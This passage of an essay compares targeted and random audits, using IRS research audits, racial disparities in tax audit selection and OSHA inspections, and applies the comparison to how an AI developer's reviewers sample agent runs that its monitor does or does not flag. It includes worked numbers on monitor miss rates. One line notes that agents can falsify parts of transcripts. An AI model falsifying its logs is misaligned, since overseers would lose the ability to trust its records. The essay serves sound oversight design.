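None of these trials compares random audits with an equal number of predictable ones. The Brazilian study comes closest to testing unpredictable audits, but both of its groups were subject to the same audit lottery. If fear of the lottery had made every mayor in the country honest, both groups would have improved equally and the study would have found no effect. The study may therefore have missed most of the benefit of unpredictability, though it is also possible that no such benefit exists.

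The case for unpredictable audits still depends on the theory and simulations of inspection games. A direct test would give two groups the same number of audits, one on a known schedule and the other by lottery, and then measure violations in both. It would have to include violations in unaudited cases, as Olken's engineers did.

### How the US tax authority uses both

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses one kind of audit to find unpaid tax and another to estimate how much it fails to find. It targets most audits at returns that a score or rule marks as likely to understate the tax owed. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, with some types more likely to be selected than others. The IRS uses these research audits to estimate unpaid tax across the whole population and to update the scores that guide its targeted audits.

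The random sample is necessary because the results of targeted audits are badly misleading about everyone else. Suppose one taxpayer in ten owes an extra $10,000 and the rest owe nothing extra, so the average extra tax owed is $1,000. If half of the targeted audits find the extra tax, the average among audited returns is $5,000, five times the average for all taxpayers.

But random audits are expensive, because most of them find nothing. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) uses masked IRS audit data to test whether one set of audits can both raise revenue and produce estimates for the whole population. The method is more likely to select returns with a higher predicted yield, but it gives every return some chance of selection and weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. It recovered about as much revenue as methods designed only to maximize revenue,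 and its population estimates were unbiased.

The drawback is that the estimate varies more from one sample to the next. The researchers could adjust how much revenue they gave up for a steadier estimate. A monitoring team could likewise run a single review queue instead of separate targeted and random ones. The IRS was incorporating results from this and related research into its audit selection when the paper appeared.

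Targeting can also have unintended effects. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't observe race. The analysis covered more than 148 million returns and about 780,000 audits for tax year 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*.

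Part of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Elzayn and colleagues simulated different rules for choosing which of them to audit. Choosing returns to uncover the most unreported tax would not have raised the audit rate of Black taxpayers, but choosing them to avoid audits that find nothing tended to raise it. A low share of such audits corresponds to high precision in monitoring. A monitoring team that judges its queue by precision could similarly end up reading many small, easily confirmed failures from one kind of work and leave larger, less clear ones elsewhere unread.

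The IRS's examination and collection staff fell 36%, from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to a report by the Treasury's inspector general covered in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. In fiscal 2025 the agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, and audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

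Total tax collections still reached a record, so they did not show that checking had weakened. It is unclear how much the cuts have affected the random research sample. Damage to it would be easy to overlook, because the sample brings in little money and the selection scores would still be calculated from older data.

### Splitting 1,000 reviews a day

Suppose an AI developer's reviewers can read 1,000 runs a day. Of the runs that the developer's monitor flags, 2% are bad, compared with 0.1% of unflagged runs, though the reviewers don't know the second figure. If they read only flagged runs, they find 20 bad runs a day on average and learn nothing about the rest. If they spend 200 of their reviews on random unflagged runs, they find an average of 16 bad flagged runs a day and one bad unflagged run every five days.

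The random reviews look pointless on any single day, when they have only an 18% chance of finding anything. Over 30 days they add up:

| Daily reviews (flagged, random) | Finds among flagged runs | Finds among other runs | Total finds | Likely range for the failure rate among other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 | Unknown |
| 900, 100 | 540 | 3 | 543 | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 800, 200 | 480 | 6 | 486 | 0.04% to 0.22% |
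| 500, 500 | 300 | 15 | 315 | 0.06% to 0.16% |

(The ranges are 95% intervals for a month with exactly the expected number of finds.)

With the 800/200 split, the team gives up 120 finds among flagged runs to gain six among unflagged runs that it would otherwise have missed. To justify this, the team has to believe that one find among the unflagged runs is worth about 20 among the flagged ones.

Reviewing random runs can be worthwhile if there are many unflagged runs. If a million runs go unflagged each day and 0.1% of them are failures, monitors miss 1,000 failures a day, fifty times as many as reviewers find when they read only flagged runs. Suppose a fifth of those missed failures have a single cause, such as a badly worded instruction. The random reviews then have about a 70% chance of finding at least one example within the month. If the team recognises the problem and fixes the instruction,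 it prevents 200 failures a day, more than it missed in the whole month by reading fewer flagged runs.

The loss is also smaller than the table shows if the monitor ranks its flagged runs well. Suppose the hit rate is 2.4% for the 800 most suspicious runs and 0.4% for the other 200, which still averages 2%. Dropping those 200 then loses 24 finds over the month instead of 120. A team that trusts its monitor's ranking therefore has less reason to object to random audits.

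The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 0.1%. If only one unflagged run in a million is bad, 6,000 random reviews will almost certainly find nothing, and by the rule of three the team will learn only that the rate is probably below 0.05%. The result also depends on whether reviewers recognise failures that nobody told them to look for. If they recognise half, they will find three bad runs instead of six.

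A small team can't read enough random transcripts to find rare failures often. If Anthropic's reviewers picked a fifth of the 50 transcripts they review each week at random, they would read 520 random transcripts a year. At a failure rate of 0.1%, they would find about one failure every two years. To find more, a team that small would need a larger random sample and software to read most of it.

### Where agents differ from factories and mayors

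An audit in Brazil changed what the audited officials expected to happen to them, and an OSHA inspection made the inspected workplace safer. A deployed agent usually starts its next run with no memory that anyone reviewed the last one, so reviewing a run improves nothing until the developer changes the model, its instructions or its permissions. The 8% and 9% reductions in these studies therefore have no direct equivalent for agents.

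When the developer does make a change, however, it reaches every copy of the agent. One corrected instruction can affect millions of runs, whereas OSHA would have to visit thousands of factories to fix the same hazard in all of them. A rare find is therefore much more valuable for agents than for workplaces. This also suggests targeting audits of agents the way OSHA's better method did, by where an inspection would do the most good and not simply by where the record was worst. For agents, that means giving priority to failures that share a fixable cause.

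Records of agents' work are also far more complete. A factory inspector sees one day's conditions and a tax return contains what the taxpayer chose to report, but a reviewer can read every command in an agent's run months later if the developer kept the log. The team can draw its random sample after the runs have ended, so nothing during a run could reveal to the agent whether a person will read it. However, runs can be missing from the list used for sampling, and agents can falsify parts of transcripts.

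AI agents also change faster than workplaces do. OSHA could use injury data from 2001 to 2006 to choose which workplaces to inspect in later years, because dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous. A new model can introduce new failures within months, so a developer has to draw a new random sample with each release.

The biggest practical difference between OSHA inspections and AI reviews is cost. An OSHA inspection cost about $3,400, so 3,000 of them would cost around $10 million. If a thorough AI review costs $1 a run, as in the earlier example, the same money would pay for 10 million reviews.

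In the 800/200 split, the team could pay $20,000 a day for an AI reviewer to read 20,000 random unflagged runs, about 20 of which would be bad. The monitor has already missed these 20, so suppose the AI reviewer recognises only a fifth of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs. It would pass about 24 runs a day to the human reviewers, four of them bad, whereas human reviewers reading 200 random runs a day would find one bad run every five days. After checking those 24, they could still read 176 random runs a day to look for failures that neither AI system recognises.
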